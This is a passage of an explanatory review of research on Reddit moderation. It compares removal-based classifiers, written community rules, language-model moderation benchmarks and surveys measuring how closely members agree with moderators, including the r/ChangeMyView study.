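The 2018 study described norms in general terms, such as "no personal attacks", and did not specify what counts as an attack in a given subreddit. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, used the same removals to build a table of scores, from 0 to 1, for how strongly each phrase predicts removal in each subreddit.

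Ordinary classifiers score whole comments and aren't reliable on single phrases. Kim and colleagues therefore used a model that has to score a comment in two parts. Take the comment "You asked a stupid question". During training, the program cuts out a random stretch, such as "a stupid", and leaves a blank in the remainder, "You asked … question". BERT, a small language model from 2018, processes the two parts separately and gives each one a score for removal and a score for staying up. The program adds the two parts' scores together and converts the totals into a probability of removal:

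P(removed) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d₁ + d₂)))

Here d₁ and d₂ are the removal score minus the staying-up score for each part. If "a stupid" gets 1.5 and the rest gets −0.3, the total is 1.2, which gives a removal probability of about 0.77. If moderators removed the comment, training pushes the total up. Because the comment is split in a different place each time, the model has to learn how much each part contributes. After training, the researchers can score "a stupid" alone by dropping d₂ from the formula, which gives about 0.82.

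The scores vary a good deal between subreddits. "Russian" averages 0.56 but reaches 0.96 on r/politics, where people used it to accuse each other of being Russian spies. "Trump" scores 0.58 on r/politics and 1.00 on r/Games. Among personal attacks, direct insults to someone's intelligence average 0.84, while phrases that question someone's competence, such as "you have no idea", average 0.56. Two communities can therefore both forbid personal attacks but differ on what counts as one.

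To check whether the phrases predict removals, the researchers tested several models on 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen removed comment scores higher than a randomly chosen surviving one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on each subreddit, reading whole comments | 0.81 | 0.90 |
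| Two-part model | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Two-part model, averaging scores for three-word stretches | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| BERT trained on 60 subreddits together, without their names | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the name and the rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, given neither | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The models trained on a subreddit's own removals did much better than ChatGPT, so the removals contain information about local moderation that a general-purpose model lacked. Even scores for three-word sequences, which miss most of a comment's meaning, ranked comments better than ChatGPT did.

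The drop from 0.72 to 0.63 when ChatGPT also received the rules is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the question too. With only the name, ChatGPT had to predict whether moderators would delete the comment, while with the rules, it had to say whether the rules prohibited the comment. A correct answer to the second question can still be a wrong prediction of what moderators do if they enforce their rules loosely. ChatGPT's F1 score was higher with the rules in all five subreddits for which the paper gives separate results, rising from 0.32 to 0.48 on r/fantasyfootball. Newer language models might do better with either prompt.

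A phrase can also predict removal without being the reason for it. On r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" and "thinking about starting" had high scores. The subreddit bans separate threads about a member's own team, and people use these phrases to ask for advice about their teams. The same question might be acceptable in the right thread, but the data don't show which thread a comment came from. On r/Games, some company names had high scores. The researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of those companies. Kim and colleagues warn that models trained on these data may learn spurious correlations instead of what moderators intended.

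Some of these correlations may come from the choice of surviving comments. The removed comments span almost a year, but the surviving ones come from October and November 2016. A phrase that was popular only in the summer would appear among the removed comments but rarely among the surviving ones, so it would look like a reason for removal.

### Comments about moderators

Kim and colleagues found that the word "mod", short for moderator, had an average score of 0.68 on its own and scored above 0.9 in 12 subreddits. Chandrasekharan and colleagues had already listed abuse and criticism of moderators as a macro norm violation, but the new result raised the question of whether a comment about moderators had to be critical to violate the norm.

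The researchers had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that used the word "mod" without blaming or criticising anyone. Of the 60 subreddit classifiers they tested, 16 flagged all 50. In case the artificial comments were odd enough to confuse the classifiers, the researchers also checked real comments in their data. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments containing "mod", and in 34% they had removed more than 80%.

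These percentages are much higher than the real removal rates. Kim and colleagues balanced their data so that half the comments were removals, whereas moderators normally remove only about 5%. The odds of removal, meaning the number of comments removed for each one kept, can be corrected for this:

real odds = odds in the balanced data × (0.05 / 0.95)

A rate of 90% in the balanced data means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.05/0.95 gives 9 to 19, or a removal rate of about 32%. Similarly, 80% becomes about 17%. These figures are rough because removal rates differ between subreddits. Even after the correction, in the strictest subreddits a comment containing "mod" was more than six times as likely to be removed as an average comment.

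Balancing also makes the classifiers flag far too many comments in an ordinary thread, because half the comments they learned from had been removed. Park and colleagues' classifiers had the same problem. In one of their simulations for r/videos, at least 80 of the 97 classifiers flagged a quarter of the surviving comments, and only about one in five of those broke a macro norm. Some of the 16 classifiers might have passed a few of the neutral comments if the threshold for flagging had been higher.

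Other studies broadly support the finding that comments about moderators are unusually likely to be removed. Park and colleagues estimated that moderators removed 26% of the comments that abused or criticised them in 2016–17, compared with 4% of misogynistic or vulgar ones. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that the average community removed 102 posts and comments that didn't mention moderators for each one that did, and described the removal of such mentions as extremely rare. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding, because people may seldom write about moderators. If one post or comment in a thousand mentioned them, a share of about 1% among removals would be ten times what one would expect by chance.

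The pattern is not universal. The score for "mod" was as low as 0.18 in one subreddit. On gaming forums, the word can also mean a modification to a game, which may explain some of the low scores. In the public logs Samory studied, about 11% of approved comments fell under a topic about moderation and censorship, and some of them accused moderators of abusing their power. But those moderators chose to publish their logs, so they are probably more tolerant of criticism than most.

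These removals are good evidence of a norm among moderators against criticising moderators, but they don't show whether members share it, because members didn't make them. Members might support removing complaints that take over unrelated threads and still want to be able to object to a bad decision in public. Moderators have a personal stake in removing criticism of themselves that they lack when they remove a slur aimed at someone else, so these decisions are a less reliable sign of what members would endorse. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call the norm "problematic" and ask where members could dispute moderators' actions instead.

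A language model trained to avoid whatever the classifiers flag could learn to avoid ordinary advice as well as criticism. If a newcomer to a forum asks how to appeal against a removal, for example, the model might not give the natural answer, which is to message the mods. Developers could leave comments about moderators out of the training data, or ask members to judge those comments separately.

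### Missing reasons and ageing data

Neither study's data showed why a particular comment was removed, or whether a moderator or AutoModerator removed it. Access to moderation logs would only partly solve this. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of logs from 24 subreddits, found an interpretable reason for only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments, or about 16%.

Another problem is that the classifiers and annotators were given comments without the surrounding conversation, so neither could determine whether "Definitely, I agree" was a harmless reply or an endorsement of a threat. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also point out that the method can't detect a norm that nobody breaks. If no one had ever posted spoilers on a television forum, its classifier could not learn that moderators would remove them.

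The data are also almost a decade old. Three of the original 100 subreddits, r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/soccerstreams, no longer exist, but their classifiers were among those used to identify macro norms. Park and colleagues repeated the collection in December 2020 and found that moderators were removing a larger share of almost every kind of violation. A model trained on the original removals would reproduce the more lenient enforcement of 2016.

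Updating the data has since become harder. In 2023 Reddit began charging heavy users of its data interface and cut off Pushshift, the public archive from which Park and colleagues got surviving comments. It later restored access only for moderators. Under the interface's terms, training AI models on users' content also requires permission. A team that wanted to save and recheck millions of comments today would probably need Reddit's agreement, which helps to explain why a 2025 study relied on removals from 2016. Published moderation logs are an alternative that also includes approvals, but they cover only communities whose moderators choose to publish them.

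## Written rules compared with what moderators enforce

A community's written rules seem to fill two gaps in the removal record. They state standards that removals don't explain, and they can include norms that nobody breaks. Rules are also short and public, so a developer can paste them into a language model's instructions instead of collecting millions of removed comments. How well the rules substitute for those comments depends on how they came to be written and whether moderators enforce them.

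### Which communities write rules

Many communities have no written rules. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, examined 1,000 subreddits chosen at random from the 10,000 most popular and found that 523 had rules, averaging about seven each. They then trained a classifier to recognise rules in subreddits' descriptions, ran it on 100,000 subreddits, many of them small or inactive, and found that only about a quarter had rules.

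A subreddit's popularity was the only numerical characteristic that clearly predicted whether it had rules, but its subject also mattered. Rules appeared in 79% of the subreddits about writing but in only 6% of those that Fiesler and colleagues labelled "personal", which seemed to be spaces for small groups of friends and had about twenty subscribers on average. Such groups can have firm standards without writing them down, so the lack of a rule against something is weak evidence that a community permits it, especially if the community is small.

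Research on 67,545 rules in 5,225 subreddits found that members' views of how their community was governed improved immediately after moderators added a rule, but that the effect diminished after six months. Some of the early improvement may be relief that moderators had responded to a complaint, which would fade as members got used to the rule or found that it made little difference. Whatever the reason, members' first reaction to a rule is a poor guide to whether they will endorse it after seeing it at work.

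### Where rules come from

Moderators often borrow rules from elsewhere, so a written rule may not be a community's own statement of its standards. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, traced this borrowing through Internet Archive copies of the front pages of 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and 2023. They used a language model to sort 34,342 rule texts into twelve categories. The model agreed with the majority of three human coders on 67% of a test sample. After correcting for chance, its agreement was only slightly lower than the coders' agreement with one another.

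Rules against off-topic or low-effort posts were the most common, and rules about harassment and civility were also widespread. Moderators revised both kinds less often, relative to how common they were, than any other kind. Among subreddits whose rules first appeared in the archive between 2011 and 2013, 37% to 51% each year started with few rules of any kind. Later subreddits more often started with a set of rules about civility, or about topic and format.

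To find out what makes a rule spread, Van Koevering and colleagues looked at pairs of subreddits month by month. They estimated how likely one subreddit was to adopt a certain kind of rule when the other already had it. They then compared pairs with different connections, such as shared moderators, shared members or a similar topic.

A subreddit's size predicted whether it would adopt a rule, whatever the kind. Shared moderators predicted the spread of rules against off-topic posts, which suggests that moderators carry these rules from one of their subreddits to another. Subreddits with similar topics also tended to adopt each other's rules about content, but not about conduct such as harassment.

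Subreddits that shared members did not have more similar rules. Shared membership was negatively associated with 14 of 19 outcomes (kinds of rule and overall rule sets) and had no statistically significant positive association with any. One would expect communities with the same members to have similar rules if rules simply expressed what members want, although people can want different things in different places. For example, a member of a strict history forum may join another forum for its jokes.

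Reddit's own actions also affect which rules moderators write. After the company banned a number of subreddits in June 2020, communities became less likely to copy each other's rules against hate speech and harassment. Van Koevering and her colleagues suggest that communities needed these rules less once the company was enforcing them directly. If so, a subreddit without a rule against hate speech may be relying on Reddit's rule.

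These patterns are correlations in unevenly archived data, and they can't show what any moderator was thinking. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from interviews with 40 people who run subreddits, fan wikis or servers on the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites that exchange posts. Few had thought up a set of rules when they founded their community, and most had looked for another community's rules to use as a template.

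Some server administrators copied every rule from mastodon.social, the largest server of its kind, and never changed them. One reason is that any server can block another, so familiar rules reassure other administrators that someone is moderating. Subreddit moderators talked more about setting their community apart, and did not describe copying rules purely to look legitimate. One moderator helps run two question-and-answer subreddits, one rigorous and one relaxed, and uses the rules to keep them distinct.

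Members had a say in some of these rules. One subreddit's moderators surveyed members every quarter and offered them several ways to deal with advertising from corporate blogs, which led to a new rule. Another subreddit polls its members when they seem unhappy with a rule. Many of those polls split about evenly, and the moderators try again a month later. A rule made this way is much better evidence of what members endorse than one that came from a template, but the text of a rule doesn't usually include how it was made.

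Only nine of the 40 interviewees ran subreddits, and Kiene and colleagues deliberately recruited from groups of communities with similar rules. The interviews therefore show how copying happens but not how common it is.

A copied rule can still be one that members want. It is weak evidence of this because it would probably be there anyway. The strength of the evidence can be written as a ratio:

P(the rule is there, if members want it) / P(the rule is there, if they don't)

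Suppose 90% of communities whose members want a civility rule have one, but so do 80% of the others, because it came with the template. The rule is then only about 1.1 times as likely to appear where members want it as where they don't. Seeing it would raise a 50% estimate that members want it to only 53%. Now suppose an unusual rule, such as a ban on accusing opponents of being paid to post, exists in 20% of communities whose members want it and 1% of the others. It is 20 times as likely to appear where members want it, so seeing it would raise a 50% estimate to 95%. These figures are invented, but they show why an unusual rule can be stronger evidence of what members want than a common one.

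One subreddit moderator told Kiene and his colleagues that the team periodically rewrites its rules to match how it has been applying them. Rules written this way summarize past decisions and go out of date as moderators' decisions change.

### Matching removals to rules

To compare rules with enforcement, researchers need to know which rule a moderator was applying. In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) used cases where moderators had publicly named the rule. They collected up to 500 recent comments from each moderator of the 100,000 largest subreddits. They kept replies to removed comments that cited a rule by number or quoted its exact words, and recovered the removed comments from the Pushshift archive. The resulting dataset, NormVio, contains about 20,000 conversations that end in a removed comment and 32,000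 that don't, taken from the same posts.

The rules that moderators wrote were spread fairly evenly across nine types, with many about format and content, but the violations they cited leaned towards incivility and harassment. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues go further and state that most rules are not enforced in practice.

NormVio is too selective to show which rules moderators ignore. A rule could also be missing from the citations because members obey it, because AutoModerator enforces it, or because moderators remove violations without explanation. If members obey a rule, its text may be the only record of the norm.

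Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for It*, avoided some of these problems by using Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit that publishes its moderation logs. Lemmy communities usually list their rules in their descriptions, so the researchers could recover the rules in force at the time of each removal. They matched 80% of moderators' stated reasons to a rule by its number and the rest by similarity of wording. The resulting dataset has 19,016 removed comments from 413 communities, plus a random sample of comments that had stayed up. It still lacks removals for which the moderator gave no reason.

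ModQ is a pair of small language models that take a comment and all of its community's rules as input. The better of the two scores the comment against each rule and selects the rule with the highest score. On Lemmy, it distinguished removed comments from surviving ones with an F1 of about 0.87. That figure probably overstates its performance, because the surviving comments were chosen at random and are easy to recognise.

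ModQ did better than earlier systems on most types of rule. It was less accurate on communities and rules that weren't in its training data, although it still generally did better than the other systems there. Some of its success therefore came from familiarity with past decisions, and results from a much simpler model suggest that past decisions alone can support fairly accurate predictions. Samory and colleagues trained a word-based classifier for each community to predict the number of the violated rule without access to the rule's text. On Lemmy, these classifiers' F1 scores for the various types of rule were only 0.02 to 0.10 below ModQ's.

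The same classifier did no better than chance on NormVio. This fits the explanation, since NormVio has about 22 comments per community and the Lemmy data has nearly 100. Given enough past decisions, a model can reproduce moderators' decisions fairly well without access to the rules.

### Choosing the rule that a comment broke

A harder test is to give a model the rules and no training on past decisions. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this, built from 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules in 1,989 Reddit communities. The model reads a comment, the subreddit's description and all its rules, and sometimes the surrounding discussion. It must pick the rule the comment broke or answer that it broke none.

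The researchers began with about nine million comments by moderators. They converted each comment, and each of the subreddit's current rules, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. They kept a comment if it closely resembled exactly one rule. A language model then checked that the moderator was announcing a violation. When three of the researchers labelled 100 of the moderators' comments by hand, the automatic labels were right for 96.

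Each violation was paired with a comment from the same post, at a similar depth in the discussion, that no moderator had replied to. This pairing stops a model from succeeding just by recognising heated topics. Half of the comments are violations, so a model that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50%.

GPT-5.2, the strongest model in the test, scored 55.0% when it saw only the comment and the rules, and 57.7% when it also saw the discussion, the original post and labels showing who wrote what. The best open model, from the Qwen3-VL family, scored 52.4%. Kachwala and colleagues conclude that even GPT-5.2 is only slightly better than the trivial baseline.

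This comparison understates GPT-5.2's performance because the baseline never catches a violation. GPT-5.2 picked the right rule, from lists that typically contain seven or eight, for 43.3% of violations and cleared 72.1% of compliant comments. If catching a violation counts twice as much as clearing a compliant comment, GPT-5.2 scores 52.9% and the baseline 33.3%.

GPT-5.2 would still make a poor moderator. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 comments break a rule, which is close to the usual removal rate on Reddit. At its PluRule rates, GPT-5.2 would identify the right rule for about 22 of the violations and wrongly flag about 265 of the 950 comments that follow the rules. The real number of false flags might be lower, because PluRule's compliant comments come from discussions where a moderator had stepped in and are probably harder to judge than most. Newer models may also do better.

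Results varied widely by type of rule. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 69% for civility and 63% for self-promotion, but 44% for relevance and 43% for low-effort comments, which is worse than the baseline. "Be civil" means roughly the same thing in most places, but the standard for low effort would be quite different on a forum for jokes than on one for historians, and the rule may not explain the difference.

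Some errors on PluRule are debatable. In an argument about a hotel development on r/santamonica, a subreddit for the Californian city, one person told another "You must work for Dell" and called Dell "a right wing a-hole". The subreddit has a rule about respecting other members and another against accusing people of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the first, but the moderator had cited the second. Either rule seems a reasonable basis for removing the comment, but PluRule counts only the moderator's choice as correct.

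The labels contain other errors too. The comments date from before March 2023 but the rules are from November 2025, so some moderators may have been enforcing a rule that has since changed. A comment that received no reply from a moderator may also have broken a rule without anyone noticing. Even someone who applied the written rules perfectly would therefore score below 100%. The data also lacks many of the worst comments, because moderators often remove them without explanation.

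### Adding past decisions

The models in PluRule were given the written rules but no past moderation decisions. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) provided such decisions in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read text as a language model does but choose an answer from a list instead of writing one. For each comment, they showed the model the five most similar comments from the same subreddit and what had happened to each one. These examples included both violations and comments that had broken no rule.

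Their main experiment used the six communities with the most data in PluRule, including r/changemyview and r/excel. A shorter list of possible answers makes the choice easier and so raises the score. The fairest test of precedents is therefore to add them without changing the full list of rules. The table gives Jev's results in per cent.

| What Jev read | Rules it could choose from | Exact accuracy | Violated rule identified | Compliant comment cleared |
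|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | All | 52.7 | 37.1 | 68.3 |
| Rules and precedents | All | 65.1 | 62.3 | 67.8 |
| Rules | Those with recorded violations | 59.3 | 46.5 | 72.2 |
| Rules and precedents | Those with recorded violations | 67.5 | 65.5 | 69.5 |
| Precedents | Those broken in the five precedents | 72.5 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Rules and precedents | Those broken in the five precedents | 71.1 | 66.0 | 76.1 |

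With all the rules available, precedents raised Jev's exact accuracy by 12.35 percentage points. The whole gain came from violations, where Jev identified the violated rule in 62.3% of cases, up from 37.1%. Its accuracy on compliant comments hardly changed.

Precedents might help by showing what a vague rule means in practice, for example through three comments that moderators removed as "low effort", or simply by showing which rules moderators use. The third row of the table helps to separate these explanations. There, Jev saw no precedents, but the researchers had dropped every rule without a recorded violation in that community's data. This alone raised accuracy by 6.6 points, so a good part of the difficulty comes from rules that moderators rarely or never cite. Adding precedents to the shortened list raised accuracy by another 8.2 points, so the individual cases gave Jev useful information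 beyond which rules were active.

The rule texts added little once Jev had the precedents. The last two rows compare Jev's choices from the same short list with and without the full texts. With them, it identified slightly more violated rules but cleared fewer compliant comments, and its overall accuracy fell from 72.5% to 71.1%. However, the precedents still included the names of the rules, and a name like "No spam" conveys a good deal.

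Mazzoni and Failla also tested Jev on sentences labelled under Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies, giving it similar labelled sentences as precedents but no policy texts. Jev's exact accuracy was 52.5% when arbitrary codes replaced the policies' names, compared with 50.9% with the original names. With the policy texts alone, its accuracy was only 29.4%. These results suggest that labelled examples may be enough to define the categories, even without the policies' names.

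This may explain why reading a subreddit's rules didn't clearly help ChatGPT predict removals. A short rule leaves most of the judgment to the person who applies it. "No low-effort posts" doesn't specify how much effort is enough, but a few examples of posts that moderators removed and posts they kept give a rough idea.

Precedents helped less across PluRule's full test set, which includes many small communities. Jev's accuracy rose 5.2 points, from 48.4% to 53.6%, and it identified the violated rule in 43.9% of cases, up from 35.3%. One reason for the smaller gain is that many communities had no precedents. In this experiment, the researchers took precedents only from PluRule's training data, which covers 861 of the 1,989 communities. The other 1,128 have one violation each, which PluRule reserves for testing. These communities make up about 40% of the test set, and precedents could not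 help Jev there. If the whole improvement came from the remaining 60%, accuracy rose roughly 8.6 points in communities with at least one precedent.

The result for the six large communities doesn't seem to depend on how the researchers chose the precedents. In the main experiment, Jev's precedents could come from anywhere in a community's data, including PluRule's test set. In a separate check on the same communities, Mazzoni and Failla allowed precedents only from the training data, and Jev's accuracy still rose from 56.1% to 67.5%. Laya's accuracy in the six communities, however, fell slightly with precedents, from 38.1% to 36.7%, and it rarely identified the right rule with or without them. Most of the evidence that precedents help on Reddit therefore comes from one model.

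All of these scores measure agreement with moderators, not with members. In the invented bicycle repair thread, most of the surveyed members wanted the complaint about moderators left up. A model that had only the rules would leave it up, while one with precedents might learn to remove it.

Mazzoni and Failla warn that precedents may reproduce past inconsistency and bias. Written rules at least give members something to cite when they think a removal was unfair. If the rules and precedents conflict, a developer can't tell from either which one members would support and would have to ask them.

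## Do members agree with moderators? The r/ChangeMyView survey

In *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether members support the subreddit's removals. They showed 798 people who comment there a set of comments that moderators had ruled on, and asked what they would have done. They distinguish policy support, which is agreement with a rule as written, from practice support, which is agreement with the decisions moderators make under it. Policy support was high, but practice support was much lower.

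### How the survey worked

The study needed private moderation records, so Koshy and colleagues approached the moderators of 20 subreddits, each with at least 100,000 subscribers and some distinctive rules. Most were uncomfortable giving outsiders access to their queue and log, and only r/ChangeMyView agreed to all the procedures. Over twelve weeks in 2021, the researchers collected about 441,000 comments from the subreddit, along with members' reports and moderators' decisions.

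In spring 2022, researchers sent 8,376 survey links to people who had just commented on the subreddit, and just under one in ten completed the survey. Each participant read five comments that someone had reported for breaking a rule, along with the original post and the comment above each one. Participants said what they would do with each comment as a moderator and what they thought the real moderators would do. The survey covered 1,876 comments, and the researchers planned for two participants to rate each one.

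Participants gave these answers before seeing any rules. They then tried to pick the subreddit's five comment rules from a list of ten, and rated their support for each real rule from 1 to 5. Finally, they returned to the same comments, this time with the rules displayed, and selected any that applied.

### Separating disagreement from chance

Two ratings are too few to show what members think of a comment. If 60% of all members would remove it, there is still a 16% chance that both of the people who happen to rate it would keep it. Koshy and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates the underlying tendencies instead of comparing raw answers. It gives each comment an unseen score and turns this into a probability:

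P(member would remove the comment) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + s)))

Here c is the comment's score and s is the member's general strictness. A member of average strictness, for whom s is zero, has a 60% chance of voting to remove a comment with a score of 0.4. Each comment also has scores for members' predictions, for their answers about which rules apply, and for the moderators' actual decision. Each score is very uncertain on its own, but the model can estimate from hundreds of comments how strongly the scores are correlated.

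The researchers then used the model to simulate the survey many times and calculated the correlation between members' probability of favouring removal and a simulated moderator's decision. A correlation of 0 would mean that members' opinions gave no indication of what moderators would do. A correlation of 1 is possible only if moderators are completely predictable. Suppose moderators have an 80% chance of removing each comment in one half of a sample and a 20% chance in the other half, and members' probabilities match these exactly. The correlation would be only 0.6. A low correlation can therefore be partly due to inconsistent moderators, even if members share their general standard.

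### Support for the rules and for the removals

The table shows how members responded to each rule. A "delta" is a point that people on r/ChangeMyView award to a commenter who has changed their view. The last two columns cover the comments that two members rated.

| Rule | Example of a violation | Average support for the rule (out of 5) | Ratings in favour of removal | Comments on which one member would remove and the other would not |
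|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct replies must challenge the post's author or ask a clarifying question | Simply agreeing with the author | 4.5 | 36% | 43% |
| 2. No rudeness or hostility | "You're kind of a tool" | 4.1 | 43% | 37% |
| 3. No accusations of bad faith | Telling the author they don't want to hear the other side | 3.5 | 26% | 28% |
| 4. Award deltas only for a real change of view | A delta given out of gratitude | 4.5 | 12% | 15% |
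| 5. Contribute meaningfully | A comment that is only a joke | 4.1 | 33% | 32% |

For every rule except Rule 3, more than 70% of participants rated their support at 4 or 5. But the correlation between members' opinions and moderators' decisions ranged from about 0.15 for Rule 1 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.27) to 0.45 for Rule 4 (0.31 to 0.59).

In a simplified case where members want half of the reported comments removed and moderators remove half, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that moderators remove 57.5% of the comments members want removed and 42.5% of those members want to keep. With a correlation of 0.45, the figures would be 72.5% and 27.5%.

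The gap was widest for Rule 1. Participants predicted that moderators would remove 39% of the comments reported under it, but the moderators had removed 80%. Participants' own preferences were slightly more lenient than their predictions, although Rule 1 was one of the two rules they liked best.

Members' predictions of moderators' decisions correlated at 0.89 with their own preferences and matched the actual decisions only slightly better than those preferences did. Participants seem to have had little to go on except their own opinion, even though the subreddit's moderators publish detailed guidelines and publicly explain most removals. Explanations may not help members much because, as Koshy and colleagues point out, members can't read the removed comments. This also makes a lack of protest weak evidence of support. The rules had been fairly stable for years, perhaps partly because members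 didn't know how strictly moderators enforced them.

Members also disagreed with each other. On 30% of the comments, one participant wanted removal and the other didn't, and this was the most common result for Rules 1 and 2. A preference pair would hide the split, as with the joke in the bicycle thread, but a developer could preserve it by training a model to predict the share of members who would remove the comment. But this disagreement can't explain the difference in strictness between moderators and members. On Rule 1, moderators removed comments at more than twice the rate members favoured.

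Some members may have agreed that a comment was bad but thought removal too harsh. When asked for their own preference, participants suggested some other action in 6% of their answers, such as warnings, locking the replies or making the comment less visible. Moderators already usually warn people before removing anything under Rule 4, which had the highest correlation. A log of only removals and approvals can't show whether members object to the judgment or to the penalty.

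### The comments and members in the survey

Every comment in the main sample had been contested at least once, since its author thought it fit to post and someone else reported it. Agreement between members and moderators must be higher across the whole subreddit. Suppose members report 50 out of 1,000 comments, and the majority view matches the moderators' decision on 30 of these and 940 of the rest. Agreement would be 60% on the reported comments but 97% overall.

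The lower figure is more relevant for training a model. Developers need a moderation log mainly for borderline comments, on which r/ChangeMyView's moderators and members often differed, and have little need of one to learn that a polite, relevant reply is acceptable. However, the survey overrepresents rare violations, because the researchers first picked a rule at random and then a comment reported under it.

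Participants had typically posted four comments on the subreddit in the previous month, compared with nine for everyone who received a link, and their accounts were older. Koshy and colleagues adjusted the results for activity, account age, past removals and whether someone moderated any subreddit, which hardly changed them. The adjustment assumes that people who ignored the survey would have answered like participants with a similar history, which nobody can check from these data.

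Among people who were otherwise similar, those who commented more on r/ChangeMyView were more likely to support all five rules, and those with more removed comments were less likely to. Having a comment removed may turn people against the rules, or people who dislike the rules may break them more often. Either way, a developer who surveyed only the regulars would find more support than one who surveyed everybody. The researchers could not contact people who read without commenting, and they warn that the survey overestimates agreement if disputes with moderators stop people from commenting.

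One subreddit can't show how common this pattern is. Moderators who open their records to researchers and explain their removals are probably more responsive to members than most, so agreement may be lower elsewhere. r/ChangeMyView's moderators also have to make some unusual judgments, such as whether a reply challenges any part of someone's view, which could make agreement lower there than in other subreddits. But agreement was no higher for Rule 2, which covers the ordinary rudeness that moderators penalise across nearly all of Reddit, than for the subreddit's more distinctive rules.

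### Evidence from other communities

Larger studies cover many more communities but use less direct questions. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'?*, surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about 2,151 subreddits. Participants ranked nine values by importance, including quality of content, safety and democracy (defined as community input into moderators' decisions). Moderators gave democracy an average rank of 7.2, where 9 is the least important, while other members of the same communities gave it 5.8. Moderators ranked safety and engagement as more important than other members did.

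Moderators and other members both appear to want their communities to be somewhat more democratic, but moderators want a smaller increase. The paper reports that moderators want their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members do, which makes the difference sound more dramatic than it is. The percentage compares average answers to a question with three options: less focus on democracy, about the same, or more. Moderators averaged 0.15 and other members 0.35, and positive scores appear to mean a wish for more.

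These differences might help explain the r/ChangeMyView results. A moderator who values safety more would probably remove more borderline insults, although Weld and colleagues did not compare anyone's values with their decisions. Members considered democracy one of the least important values on the list, so people can evidently disagree with many removals without caring much about having a say in them.

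*Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* uses a language model to classify 1.89 million public posts and comments from 2020 and 2021 by their attitude to the community's own moderators. About 40% were negative, 9% were positive and the rest were neutral. In most kinds of community, people were more negative where moderators removed more content. Outside news communities, the negative share was 26% where moderators removed at most 1% of content and 33% where they removed between 2% and 3%. In news communities, it fell from 48% to 39% between the same two levels of removal.

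The contrast suggests that members of different communities want different amounts of moderation. But public remarks are a poor measure of support for particular decisions, because satisfied members have little reason to mention moderators. The negative category also combines complaints that moderators remove too little with complaints that they remove too much. The researchers tried to separate the two, but their classifier wasn't reliable enough.

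A more recent study, *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026), compares members' decisions with those of paid moderators and an AI system on ten real comments from the news portal AOL. The comments included threats, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and the exposure of private information. OpenWeb, which runs the comment system, asked 863 registered users whether each comment should stay up. Users chose to keep the comments in 66% of their decisions. The professional moderators had approved five of the ten, and the AI system had marked seven for publication.

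Users' decisions matched the AI system's 65% of the time and the professionals' 54% of the time. Much of this difference is because the AI system was about as lenient overall as the users. Given how often each chose to publish, chance alone would produce 56% agreement between users and the AI system and 50% between users and professionals. The AI system also had a different job, which was only to decide whether a comment could appear before a moderator checked it, so its decisions to publish were not final.

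Users also gave reasons for their decisions. In 38% of their decisions to keep a comment, they said it wasn't toxic. In another 35%, they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. If a developer treated every vote to keep a comment as approval, the resulting model would therefore learn to imitate comments that many of the voters disliked.

The study used only two comments of each type, so it can't show how users judge hate speech or threats in general. Users also saw each comment without the article or the rest of the conversation. Barnoy doesn't treat the professionals' decisions as the correct standard, since they apply the publisher's policies and must consider its legal and reputational risks.

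### Whether moderators know better

Moderators might be right to differ from members, because they know the rules and have more experience applying them. If that explains the results, a developer could reasonably trust the removals over the survey. Koshy and colleagues' data allow a partial test of this explanation.

Members knew the rules less well than moderators presumably do. Only 13% of members correctly sorted all ten real and decoy rules, although members recognised the average real rule 82% of the time. They became much stricter once they had the rules in front of them. For every rule except the fourth, they thought a rule applied to about the same share of comments as moderators had removed. Members' weaker knowledge of the rules could therefore explain much of the difference in strictness between them and moderators.

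It explains much less about which comments to remove. When members judged comments with the rules in view, their judgments correlated only slightly more with moderators' decisions, and the increase was too small to rule out chance. Koshy and colleagues suggest that the rules, as written, may not have a single clear interpretation. In the final task, participants said which rules applied but were not asked whether they now wanted the comment removed. This matters for endorsement because a member could recognise that a friendly reply breaks Rule 1 and still want to keep it.

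A lack of context doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Before the survey, four of the subreddit's moderators judged 134 comments in a pilot and rarely needed more information than the researchers had provided. They contradicted each other on 14% of these comments, while members contradicted each other on 28%, so the moderators' standards seem to be more alike. But the moderators' answers differed from the real decision 26% of the time, compared with 30% for members, a smaller gap than one would expect if experience made the right decision much clearer. The researchers regard these results as preliminary because the pilot was small.

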